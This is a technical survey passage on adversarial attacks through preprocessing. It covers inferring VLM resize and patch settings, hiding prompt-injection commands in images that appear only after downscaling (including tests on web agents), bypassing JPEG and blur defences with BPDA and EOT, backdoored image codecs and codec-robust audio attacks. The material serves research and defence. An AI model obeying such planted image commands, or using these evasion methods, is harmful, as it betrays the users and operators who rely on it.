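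### Working out the preprocessing from wrong answers

An attacker needs to know the size of the final image as well as the resizing method. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (*Steal the Patch Size*, 2026) recovered that size and other hidden settings by asking models a question that any person could answer.

The model is shown a six-by-six grid of squares, each randomly given one of eight colours, and has to say how many squares there are along a side. Most VLMs first cut an image into small square patches and encode each patch separately. If the grid's squares are exactly one, two or three patches wide, every edge between squares falls on an edge between patches. Each patch then contains a single flat colour, and the model loses the edges it needs for counting. Its accuracy drops sharply at those sizes.

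Hu and colleagues therefore varied the size of the squares and looked for drops in performance at regular intervals. Claude 3.7 did badly when the squares were 28, 42, 56, 70 or 84 pixels wide, all multiples of 14, which implies patches 14 pixels wide. Claude 4.5 gave the same result, and GPT-4.1-mini's drops implied patches 16 pixels wide. The 28-pixel blocks in Anthropic's documentation would fit this finding if Claude merges its patches in two-by-two groups.

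GPT-4o showed no regular drops. This is what one would expect if the system resizes every image to the same dimensions, because the grid then fills the final image whatever its original size. To get around this, the researchers put the grid in the top-left corner of a larger black canvas. If the canvas is L pixels wide, the system resizes it to S pixels and the patches are P pixels wide, the drops should occur at intervals of

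T = P · L / S.

On a 448-pixel canvas, the drops came every 14 pixels, so the image size S had to be 32 times the patch size P. Canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels gave intervals of 15, 16 and 17 pixels, as the formula predicts. But several pairs of sizes still fit that ratio, such as 14-pixel patches in a 448-pixel image or 16-pixel patches in a 512-pixel image.

To choose between them, Hu and colleagues resized the test images to each candidate size before sending them to GPT-4o. At the size the system already used, its own resizing would change nothing further, so GPT-4o's answers should stay closest to those for the original images. They compared 512 with 448 pixels on 1,200 images. GPT-4o's answer matched its answer for the original only at 512 pixels in 320 cases, and only at 448 pixels in 109 cases. The 512-pixel size also did clearly better than the other two candidates. Most of these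 tests used GPT-4o's "low" detail setting, and OpenAI publishes the same 512-pixel limit for that setting on GPT-6 Astra.

The full procedure took about 48,000 queries per model configuration, but the drops were visible with about 8,000, which cost roughly $10 to $50. The method assumes that the system doesn't crop images and that it treats height and width alike. It may give no answer for a system that picks a different size at random each time. The researchers suggest such randomness as a defence, along with limits on suspicious series of queries.

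They then used the settings to make adversarial examples meant to fool one model but not another. They altered 1,000 photographs by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel and counted how often each model reported an object the attacker had chosen. A general attack worked 78.5 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 13.5 percent on Claude 3.7. Images prepared for GPT-4o's preprocessing worked 86.5 percent of the time on GPT-4o and 4.5 percent on Claude. Targeting Claude was much less successful, because those images fooled Claude only 18.5 percent of the time and still fooled GPT-4o 62.5 percent of the time.

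A planted instruction also depends on the resizing kernel, which this procedure doesn't reveal. To plant an instruction, an attacker could combine the procedure with Trail of Bits' test patterns.

### Words that emerge from texture

Some hidden text doesn't depend on the exact resizing method. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses attack images of detailed scenes, such as a heap of clothes, a coral reef or a basket of coffee beans. Large letters run through the broad light and dark areas of each scene. The fine texture distracts from them at full size, but shrinking the image averages the texture away and leaves the letters.

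Zhao and colleagues made these scenes with an image generator that takes a description of the scene and a black-and-white picture of the words. They generated 5,000 candidates and tested each on an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, keeping only those whose words the model failed to read at 512 by 512 pixels but read at 64 by 64. They then trained the generator on these images and repeated the process. The share of candidates that passed rose from 29.5 percent to 65.4 percent over two rounds of training, but a fourth round made the attack less effective on all four models in the final test.

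That test paired 30 short commands with 10 scenes, giving 300 images. The researchers finalized the images before showing them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model to describe an image and any text in it, once at 512 pixels and once at 64. Gemini 3 Pro then compared the descriptions with the hidden command without seeing the image. An attack succeeded if the command appeared only in the 64-pixel description.

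The success rate averaged 58.75 percent and ranged from 54.33 to 62.67 percent across the four models. The best existing generator, an off-the-shelf system for blending patterns into scenes, reached 41.08 percent. Zhao and colleagues did not run older scaling attacks for comparison, because those attacks have a different goal. The result shows that their training improved the generator, but not that the images work better than Anamorpher's.

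The average success rate fell as the shrunk image got larger, to 17.68 percent at 128 pixels, 6.85 percent at 224 and 5.60 percent at 336. Zhao and colleagues call the 64-pixel setting a stress test, and it is far below the sizes that Anthropic and OpenAI describe for their current models. OpenAI's "low" setting would leave a 512-pixel image at its original size. It would shrink a 4,096-pixel image by a factor of eight, as the 64-pixel setting did, but the study tested only 512-pixel originals.

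The definition of success also counts a command as hidden at full size if the model doesn't report it, even if a person could see it. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that people would miss the command, and Trail of Bits published side-by-side pictures but no test with viewers. This matters because Quiring and colleagues found that a scaling attack can fool a model and still be obvious to people.

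### Reading a command and acting on it

Zhao and colleagues also placed the images on a web page and let two agents use it. The page had ordinary controls and ten elements treated as attacker-controlled. They recorded whether each agent reported the hidden command and whether it did something that served the attacker, such as clicking one of the ten elements.

Gemini 3 Flash reported the command in 67.67 percent of runs, up from 37.33 percent at baseline, and GPT-4o did so in 30.33 percent, up from 12.67 percent. But the agents seldom acted for the attacker. Gemini did so in 4.00 percent of runs, against a baseline of 2.33 percent, and GPT-4o in 3.67 percent, against 1.67 percent. With 300 cases, these increases are five extra runs for Gemini and six for GPT-4o.

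Even the higher reporting rates provide little information about resizing. The task told the agents to look for hidden text, which an ordinary user would not do. The page also displayed each image at its full 512 pixels, so the agents did not receive the 64-pixel version that had worked well in the main test. The experiment shows that a command in an image can occasionally influence an agent, but it is poor evidence that resizing lets an attacker take control of one.

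### Comparing several sizes before the model reads one

Filters that work against planted pixels barely affect this attack, because the letters are large shapes rather than isolated pixels. Zhao and colleagues tested five general-purpose transformations on 100 images and found almost no effect on the attack. They then built ScaleGuard, a detector that looks for mismatches between versions of an image at different sizes.

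ScaleGuard reads the text in an image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels) with three resizing methods. If the small versions consistently contain text that is missing from the large one, it rejects the image. Ordinary photographs should rarely trigger this rule, because shrinking normally makes text harder to read.

| Defence | Images | Success without defence | Success with defence |
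|---|---|---|---|
| Area resampling | 100 | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Median filter | 100 | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| JPEG compression and area resampling | 100 | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Random masking | 100 | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| ScaleGuard, attacker unaware of it | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% |
| ScaleGuard, attacker aware of it | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% |

The aware attacker had access to the finished detector. Zhao and colleagues collected eight attack images that ScaleGuard had missed, trained the generator on them and made new images. ScaleGuard's rejection rate fell from 40 to 27.5 percent, but the new images were also less effective even when no defence was in place. This was only one round of training on very few examples, so a persistent attacker might do better.

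The success rates also depend on how strictly the answers are judged, since the main judge counted partial readings of the command as successes. When the researchers required an exact match, the unaware attack succeeded on 15.7 percent of the images without ScaleGuard and 5.7 percent with it. For the aware attack, the figures were 17.5 and 7.5 percent, a difference of a few images that could be chance. ScaleGuard appears to help under either rule, but the attack looks far less dangerous under the strict one.

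ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the first test or the 40 in the second. Seventy images are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent, which would be a nuisance on a busy service. ScaleGuard also reads every image ten times, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long this takes.

A hidden instruction tuned to one output size can break into fragments at other sizes, so it might get past ScaleGuard. An operator could reduce this risk by having ScaleGuard also check the exact version of the image that the model will receive.

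### Whether resizing only adds a disguise

One could argue that resizing is a side issue, because the harm comes from a model following instructions in text it should treat as data. On this view, resizing only lets an attacker hide that text from the user.

Good evidence supports this objection. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gave several models a picture of a tiger with written instructions on it. All of them could recognise the text, and the larger ones followed the instructions without any resizing trick. Visible pop-ups also mislead web agents. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups that looked like ordinary sign-in requests or security checks and adjusted them to each defence. The agents completed the attacker's task in about 92 percent of cases on average.

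Attackers can also hide text without relying on a resizer. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier attacks that used faint writing in browser screenshots. Trail of Bits presents the Gemini CLI attack as one of many prompt injections against coding agents, and its preferred defence would also work against visible instructions. If Gemini CLI had asked the user before sending calendar data to a stranger, the leak could have failed even though the model had read and obeyed the hidden text.

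But the disguise defeats human inspection. The Gemini CLI attack requires the user to upload the picture, and a user who saw a command to email their calendar to someone would have a reason to stop. The full-size picture gives them no such reason, however carefully they look at it. It also gives no warning to a moderator who approves it or an investigator who opens the saved file after a leak. Faint writing is at least present in the version they examine, and they could find it by raising the contrast.

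Hiding instructions so that they appear only after resizing helps an attacker less when no person looks at the image, as when an agent browses thousands of web pages by itself. It can still help against an automated checker that reads the full-size image while the agent reads a smaller one.

The objection also applies only to instructions. The image classifiers mistook a sheep for a wolf because the resizer had changed the picture, and no instructions were involved. A vision-language model has the same weakness when it reads a document. If an invoice shows one account number at full size and another after shrinking, a model that ignores every instruction in the image will still copy the wrong number.

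## JPEG, blur and bit-depth reduction as defences against adversarial examples

Some operators compress images to remove adversarial changes before the images reach the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail because people barely notice it, and much of an adversarial change sits in fine detail too. If the detail that JPEG discards overlaps with the detail that the attack alters, compression should remove most of the attack and leave the picture intact.

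Blurring and bit-depth reduction are used for similar reasons. Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which flattens abrupt changes. Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value with fewer bits. Going from eight bits to five leaves 32 brightness levels instead of 256, so a change of two or three of the original levels often disappears.

Supporters of these filters have made two claims that are easy to confuse: that a filter removes existing attacks, and that it makes the system robust, meaning that an attacker who knows about the filter still can't get through. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the second has mostly failed when researchers tested it.

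### How JPEG erases a small change

JPEG first separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution, because human eyes are less sensitive to it. It then cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. The discrete cosine transform calculates how much of each pattern the block contains:

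F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ / 16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ / 16]

Here f(x, y) is a pixel's value, u and v are the pattern's horizontal and vertical frequencies, and both sums run from 0 to 7. C is 1/√2 for a frequency of zero and 1 otherwise. The transform itself loses no information, since it turns 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients.

The main loss comes next. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size q and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies it back:

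F′ = q · round(F / q)

Fine patterns generally get larger steps than coarse ones, and a lower quality setting makes the steps larger still.

Suppose the coefficient for u = 5 and v = 1 is 50, and its step size is 40. Then 50 / 40 = 1.25, which rounds to 1, so the decoder returns 40. An attacker changes every pixel in the block by one brightness level, up where the pattern is light and down where it is dark. This raises the coefficient to about 56.6. But 56.6 / 40 = 1.41 still rounds to 1, so the decoder still returns 40 and rounding has removed the attacker's change to this coefficient.

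If the attacker changes every pixel by two levels instead, the coefficient rises by 13 to about 63.1. Dividing by 40 gives 1.58, which rounds to 2, so the decoder returns 80, a difference of 40. Rounding erases a change that stays below the threshold but can magnify one that crosses it, which helps an attacker who knows where the thresholds are.

### SHIELD and the case for compression

The best-known defence of this kind is *SHIELD*, developed at Georgia Tech and Intel by Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018). It compresses each 8-by-8 block at a quality picked at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, so that an attacker cannot predict the exact result. It also uses four retrained copies of the classifier, one for each quality, and combines their outputs by vote.

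They tested it on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The attacker had the original model's weights but built the attacks without considering any defence. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Defence | No attack | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Fast gradient sign, repeated | Fast gradient sign, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 9.8 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
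| JPEG, quality 100 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 44.0 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

The paper's headline claim that compression eliminated up to 98 percent of attacks means that plain JPEG restored 98 percent of the accuracy lost to DeepFool. SHIELD itself restored 94 percent.

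Das and colleagues ran DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner to find the smallest change that flips the model's answer. The resulting images lie just past the point where the answer changes, so almost any disturbance can change it back. Even JPEG at quality 100, which barely alters a picture, restored nearly all the lost accuracy. The results for these two attacks therefore reflect the attacks' fragility more than the protection compression gives. The fast gradient attacks made changes more than 20 times as large, and SHIELD recovered much less accuracy against them.

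Compression was attractive partly because it was fast. An ordinary desktop computer compressed all 50,000 images in under two minutes, at least 14 times faster than it could apply a median filter. However, compression reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs by 3.5 points.

Das and colleagues wrote that SHIELD was no panacea and that operators should combine it with other defences. They also noted that a new technique, backward-pass differentiable approximation, might get around SHIELD, but they did not test this.

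Blurring gave similar results on traffic signs. In *FAdeML*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) used three standard attacks to make a classifier misread signs, for example a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit or a left turn as a right turn. All the attacks worked when the altered image went straight to the model, but averaging filters neutralised them. Some smoothing also improved the classifier's overall accuracy under attack, but averaging over more than about 32 neighbouring pixels lowered it because it removed features that distinguish the signs.

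*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) notes that routine preprocessing, particularly image compression, can significantly weaken black-box adversarial examples. A JPEG step gives useful protection to an operator whose only concern is someone reusing old attack images.

### Attacking through the filter

Khalid and colleagues also included the smoothing filter in their attack. They altered an image, checked the classifier's output after smoothing, and adjusted the alteration accordingly. The resulting images fooled the classifier despite the filter, although with slightly lower confidence. The paper demonstrates this on five pairs of signs and gives no general success rate.

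Another 2018 paper, *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, found that in most settings JPEG did best among the filters it compared. The paper also proposed an attack that changes only chosen components of an image, such as its low frequencies. JPEG preserves coarse patterns better than fine ones, so an attacker can put the change where the codec will keep it.

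In the most influential test, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that the ICLR machine-learning conference had accepted that year, all presented as resistant to white-box attackers. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients.

The gradient measures how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. Rounding destroys this information. In the JPEG example, moving the coefficient from 50 to 51 leaves the output at 40, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker's software no direction in which to change the image. The search stalls and the model looks safe, but the harmful images still exist, as the jump from 40 to 80 shows, and an attacker can find them with another search method.

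Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) provides one. Let g be the filter and f the model. A well-behaved filter returns an image close to the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the filter's slope as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) |ₓ₌x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) |ₓ₌g(x̂)

The attacker runs the current image x̂ through the real filter g and the model, then calculates the gradient as if the filter weren't there. The attacker changes the image a little in that direction and repeats. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter less over many steps, and the coefficient keeps moving until it crosses a rounding threshold. When g doesn't resemble the identity function, the attacker calculates the gradient using a smooth function that imitates g.

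The attack has to use the real filter in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack either failed completely or became many times less effective.

Random filters need a different technique. If the system resizes an image by a random amount each time, a gradient calculated for one size may be useless at the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works on average across all the transformations t that the system might pick from its distribution T:

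∇ 𝔼ₜ∼ₜ f(t(x)) = 𝔼ₜ∼ₜ ∇f(t(x)) ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

The subscript under 𝔼 means that t is drawn from T. At every step, the attacker samples k transformations, calculates the gradient for each and follows the average. The attacker must know the range of possible transformations, but not which one the system will choose next.

### What remained of the defences

Guo and colleagues proposed five filters to defend classifiers of ImageNet photographs: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG, and two that rebuild parts of the image partly at random. The strongest kept accuracy above 60 percent in the original tests. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA against JPEG and bit-depth reduction, and both together against the two random rebuilding methods. Against the strongest defence, their attack reduced accuracy to 0 percent and produced the attacker's chosen label every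 time.

A second defence, by Xie and colleagues, enlarged each image to a random size and padded it with a random border. They reported 32.8 percent accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to reduce the accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

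They completely defeated six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients and partly defeated the seventh. BPDA also worked against PixelDefend, an early defence similar to today's diffusion purifiers, which use a generative model to clean an image.

The 2018 evaluation did not include SHIELD. Because SHIELD randomly varies the JPEG quality of each block, attacking it requires the same combination of BPDA and EOT that defeated the random rebuilding methods. SHIELD would probably have failed too, but the 2018 results alone don't prove this.

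The paper also lists signs that a defence has only disrupted the attacker's software. An attack that may change an image without limit should always succeed, since it could replace the whole picture, so failure points to a flaw in the attack. An attack that takes many small steps should also do better than one that takes a single step. SHIELD's results show the reverse, since accuracy was 65.6 percent under the repeated fast gradient attack and 59.3 percent under the one-step version. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither attack was adapted to SHIELD.

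One of the two defences without obfuscated gradients was adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. It kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, when the attacker could change each pixel by about 8 levels. That is far from secure, but Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate its designers' claims. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained model did not make it more robust.

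### Twelve filters tested in 2026

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in a newer setting, where systems split work between a small model on a device and a large one in the cloud. The small model answers if it is confident; otherwise, the device sends the image to the cloud. The test system measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the small model's two most likely answers, with a threshold of 0.72.

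The attacker wants to overload the cloud, and a wrong label is only a side effect. Small changes to an image narrow the gap until the device sends the image to the cloud. In a test on 1,000 images, these changes raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 percent. Gu and colleagues also simulated a cloud service near its capacity, with attackers submitting half of all requests. The slowest 1 percent of other users' cloud requests took at least 166 milliseconds before the attack and at least 1,737 milliseconds during it.

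They put 12 filter settings in front of the small model: three JPEG qualities, three bit depths, three strengths of random noise, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and a combination of bit-depth reduction and median filtering. None required retraining.

Against an attacker who ignored the filter, JPEG at quality 50 helped most, lowering the share of attacked images sent to the cloud to 85.6 percent. Random resizing and the combined filter lowered it only to between 91 and 93 percent. Gu and colleagues then repeated the attacks using BPDA for JPEG, bit depth and median filtering, and EOT for noise and resizing. The share returned to at least 99.8 percent in all 12 settings.

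The filters also made unattacked images harder to recognise, so the small model became less confident and sent more of them to the cloud. This would create some of the extra cloud work that an operator might install the filters to prevent. The strongest settings raised the share of unattacked images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 percentage points and lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 points, from 73.1 percent. No setting improved accuracy.

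The test used only one pair of models and one dataset, CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and the attacker knew everything about the small model. The attacker could also change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, a generous allowance given that half a level was enough to send nearly every image to the cloud when there was no filter. A filter might do better against an attacker limited to one or two levels, but Gu and colleagues did not test this.

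No filter can help if the attacker can choose the image, because they can submit an unaltered picture that is difficult for the small model. In a simulation that drew eight ordinary images at random, at least one went to the cloud 99 percent of the time.

For this reason, Gu and colleagues propose limiting how much cloud work each client can cause, which doesn't depend on removing or detecting an altered image. Their strictest version kept delays short for users who had logged in. It also turned away 52.1 percent of the legitimate cloud requests from users who had not logged in, and gave those users the small model's answer instead.

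### When the attacker has to guess the filter

BPDA and EOT assume that the attacker knows the filter and the model. A commercial service usually reveals neither, and an attacker may see only the final label. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) studied this case in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*.

An attacker who sees only the model's labels typically starts with an image the model gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original, sending the model many slightly different versions to learn where the label changes. A lossy stage interferes with this search because two versions may become identical after compression, in which case the second query gives the attacker no new information.

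The table gives ‖δ‖₂, the overall size of the change δ that one such attack, HopSkipJump, had to make to an image to fool an ImageNet classifier. A smaller number means a more successful attack.

| Stage before the model | Attacker ignores the stage | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | not applicable |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1,024 to 224 pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
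| Reduction to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| A learned compressor | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Ignoring a preprocessing stage can make the input change an attacker needs to fool the model about seven times as large. More queries don't solve this problem. In tests of a related attack, progress levelled off after around 10,000 queries, and the attacker who ignored the stage never caught up with one who accounted for it.

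To account for resizing, the attacker sends images that are already the model's input size, which the resizer doesn't change. Once the attack works at that size, the attacker uses a formula to find the smallest change to the full-size original that produces the same result. JPEG requires another method because its output can take only certain values. The attacker compresses each trial image before sending it, so that the service's own compression doesn't erase any difference between queries. The attacker then works backwards from the result using a smooth approximation of JPEG.

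JPEG compression made the classifier easier to fool when the attacker accounted for it. The attacker then needed a change of only 1.5, compared with 3.6 without compression. Reducing the bit depth to 4 bits also made the classifier slightly easier to fool. Rounding probably explains part of this, since a small change that crosses a rounding threshold becomes a larger one by the time it reaches the model.

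An attacker can find out which preprocessing stage a service uses with a kind of collision test. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. These images are so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change is likely to flip one of the labels. The attacker then guesses a stage, say JPEG at quality 80, and alters both images in a way the stage would erase. If the labels stay the same through repeated trials, the guess is probably right.

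Sitawarin and colleagues tested how many queries an attacker needs to identify a model's preprocessing, using models hosted on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Identifying a JPEG quality between 50 and 100 took about 70 queries on average, and identifying a crop took 52. Identifying an arbitrary resizing method and size took 632, but only about 49 if the attacker considered just the common ones. The attacker has to do this only once for each service and can use the result for every later image. Keeping the filter secret therefore adds very little protection against an attacker already prepared to send thousands of queries.

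Some stages made attacks harder even when the attacker accounted for them. With the learned compressor in the table, a neural network, the attacker needed a change more than four times as large as with no preprocessing. Chains of ordinary stages also helped the defence. In a harder test, where the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, the necessary change was 19.1 with no preprocessing. With resizing, cropping and JPEG in sequence, it was 283.1 for an attacker who ignored them and 153.7 for one who accounted for them. These figures are for one attack method, and a better method could lower them, as BPDA and EOT did for the filters of 2018.

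## Attacks on learned compressors and purifiers

The learned compressor in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests resisted attacks better than JPEG or resizing, but those attacks targeted the classifier that received its output. The compressor is also a neural network, so an attacker can target it directly.

Like a classifier, a learned compressor or purifier can fail when its input is changed slightly. An attacker may also be able to poison its training data or supply weights that contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger.

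### How a learned codec stores an image

A codec compresses data and later restores it. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design of a learned image codec. An encoder network turns the image x into an array of numbers, the latent code, which the codec rounds to whole numbers ŷ. An entropy model estimates the probability of each whole number, and an entropy coder writes likelier numbers with fewer bits. A decoder network then turns ŷ into the restored image x̂.

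Training minimises the sum of two costs:

L = 𝔼[−log₂ p(ŷ)] + λ · 𝔼‖x − x̂‖²

The first term is the file size in bits. A number with an estimated probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The second term is the error in the restored image, and λ sets how much error counts the same as one bit.

An attacker can increase either the file size or the reconstruction error. Pushing the latent code towards improbable values makes the file larger, which raises storage and traffic costs. Increasing the error damages the picture that a person or a model receives. *T-MLA* (Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attack, MALICE, that made files up to 56 times larger while the pictures still looked normal.

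### Damaging the output with an invisible change

T-MLA itself targets picture quality. The attacker has the codec's weights and looks for a change that is invisible in the input but does visible harm after compression. The paper measures both in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / e)

Here e is the typical error per pixel, in brightness levels. It is less than half a level at 55 decibels and about 14 levels at 25 decibels.

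T-MLA first applies a wavelet transform, which splits the image into a coarse version and several layers of detail by taking averages and differences of neighbouring pixels. Large detail coefficients usually belong to edges, and small ones to faint texture or flat areas. The attack then alters each coefficient w with noise n:

w̃ = sign(w) · log(e^|w| + n) ≈ w + sign(w) · n · e^(−|w|)

In this formula, where e is the base of natural logarithms, setting n = 0.03 moves a coefficient close to zero by almost 0.03 but a coefficient of 2 by only 0.004. Most of the change so goes into texture, where people are unlikely to notice it. The software runs the altered image through the codec and adjusts the noise until the input and the output both reach chosen PSNR targets.

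Kalmykov and colleagues tested three codecs on about 150 photographs. The table compares T-MLA with a standard attack that changes pixels directly. All figures are in decibels relative to the original photograph.

| Codec | T-MLA, altered input | T-MLA, output | Pixel attack, altered input | Pixel attack, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020-Anchor | 55.8 | 25.0 | 40.2 | 8.9 |
| Cheng2020-Attention | 49.1 | 25.2 | 30.7 | 6.4 |
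| LIC-TCM | 54.3 | 25.7 | 34.4 | 11.0 |

The pixel attack damaged the output far more than T-MLA did, but it also changed the input more. T-MLA typically changed a pixel by less than one level.

The paper reports a drop of 25 to 30 decibels. This appears to be the gap between the altered input and the output, and a lossy codec produces this kind of gap on any photograph. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Cheng2020-Anchor returned untouched photographs at about 31 decibels on a low-quality setting, so the attack itself must have caused a much smaller loss than the paper reports. T-MLA's outputs scored about 0.97 out of 1 for structural similarity to the originals, so they were degraded but probably easy to recognise. The main experiments don't test whether a model would misread them.

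The attack damaged smooth images more than detailed ones, at least on the smallest of the three photo collections. Attacking one photograph took about 20 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, and the attacker has to repeat the work for each codec. Kalmykov and colleagues also tried a defence that runs a similar wavelet search to undo the damage. It restored picture quality in early tests, but they did not compare it systematically with other defences.

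### A backdoor in the encoder

Yu and colleagues consider an attacker who retrains only the encoder of a trained codec and leaves the entropy model and decoder unchanged. Someone who receives compressed files and has only the decoder would find nothing wrong with the decoder.

A second small network adds the trigger, a faint pattern in the same kind of frequency components that JPEG uses. The trigger changes each pixel by slightly more than one brightness level on average. One altered encoder contained four backdoors, each with its own trigger.

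This encoder performed almost exactly like the original on untouched photographs. The first trigger raised the file size from 0.26 to 9.05 bits per pixel, or from about 13 to about 445 kilobytes for a 768 by 512 photograph. The second kept the file small but cut the quality of the restored image from about 31 to 5 decibels, leaving it unrecognisable.

The other two triggers targeted a model that labels every pixel in restored images of street scenes. One trigger made it label 78.2 percent of car pixels as road, and the other made it label 95.3 percent of vegetation pixels as buildings. The restored images showed almost no visible damage, so a person checking the codec's output would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

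Blurring the input before compression weakened the quality attack on another codec, raising output quality from 3.5 to 20.8 decibels. It also lowered the quality of untouched images by about 2 decibels. When the attacker made the trigger three times as strong, output quality fell back to 4.1 decibels. A follow-up, *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024), trains triggers to survive such filters and to work against several downstream models.

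These backdoors work only if the operator runs the attacker's encoder. Yu and colleagues consider poisoning the training data less promising, because a codec learns to reproduce its own input, which leaves no separate label to falsify. T-MLA attacks an unmodified codec, so it requires neither a malicious encoder nor poisoned data.

### Hidden commands that survive audio compression

Voice messages and internet calls usually pass through a lossy codec before a model hears them. Earlier research treated the codec as a defense because compression erased adversarial changes to the sound wave. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) used a learned codec to bypass this defense.

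CodecAttack encodes a harmless recording with EnCodec, a neural audio codec, and alters the latent code instead of the sound wave. EnCodec's decoder then turns the altered code back into sound. The reasoning is that a codec's latent code holds the parts of a sound that codecs try to keep, so a change made there should survive compression by other codecs too. While searching for an effective alteration, the attack also compresses each attempt at a random bitrate with Opus, a conventional codec common in calls and messaging. It uses BPDA and EOT, described in the previous section, to account for Opus's compression during the search.

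CodecAttack alters audio to make a model produce a chosen phrase. In tests on a bank's voice agent, a job-interview screener and a music classifier, it succeeded 85.5 percent of the time on average after Opus compression at moderate bitrates. An attack that altered the sound wave directly, trained against the same range of bitrates, never succeeded more than 26 percent of the time. CodecAttack also worked on MP3 files, although MP3 was never used to optimize the attack. About 88 percent of the change to the audio lay below 4 kilohertz, where codecs use most of their bits.

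The attacker used EnCodec, but the target system did not need to include it. The attack required the audio model's weights, so the success rates don't directly apply to a commercial service that keeps its weights secret.

Neural audio codecs can also serve as a defence. Many encode sound in layers, each capturing what the previous layers left out, and keeping fewer layers compresses the sound more. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) varied the number of codec layers kept before the audio reached a speech recogniser and found that the apparent best setting depended on the attack. An operator who tunes such a defence against one attack may therefore choose the wrong setting for another.

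### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses the same process to clean a suspicious image. DiffPure first adds a limited amount of noise:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and aₜ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier receives the result. With a common noise schedule, 100 steps add noise of roughly 40 brightness levels to each pixel, which should mask an adversarial change of 8 levels.

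A diffusion purifier must add enough noise to disrupt the attack without destroying the image. *ADBM* (2024) measured this trade-off for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of diffusion steps from 100 to 150 raised accuracy under attack from 42.2 to 49.0 percent but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.4 to 87.9 percent.

An adaptive attack on DiffPure needs the gradient through the whole purification process. BPDA estimates this gradient poorly. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), blur and JPEG leave an image nearly unchanged, as BPDA assumes, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably. Computing the exact gradient by standard backpropagation requires storing the results of dozens of denoising steps, which takes more memory than most researchers had. DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by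 solving a second equation backwards.

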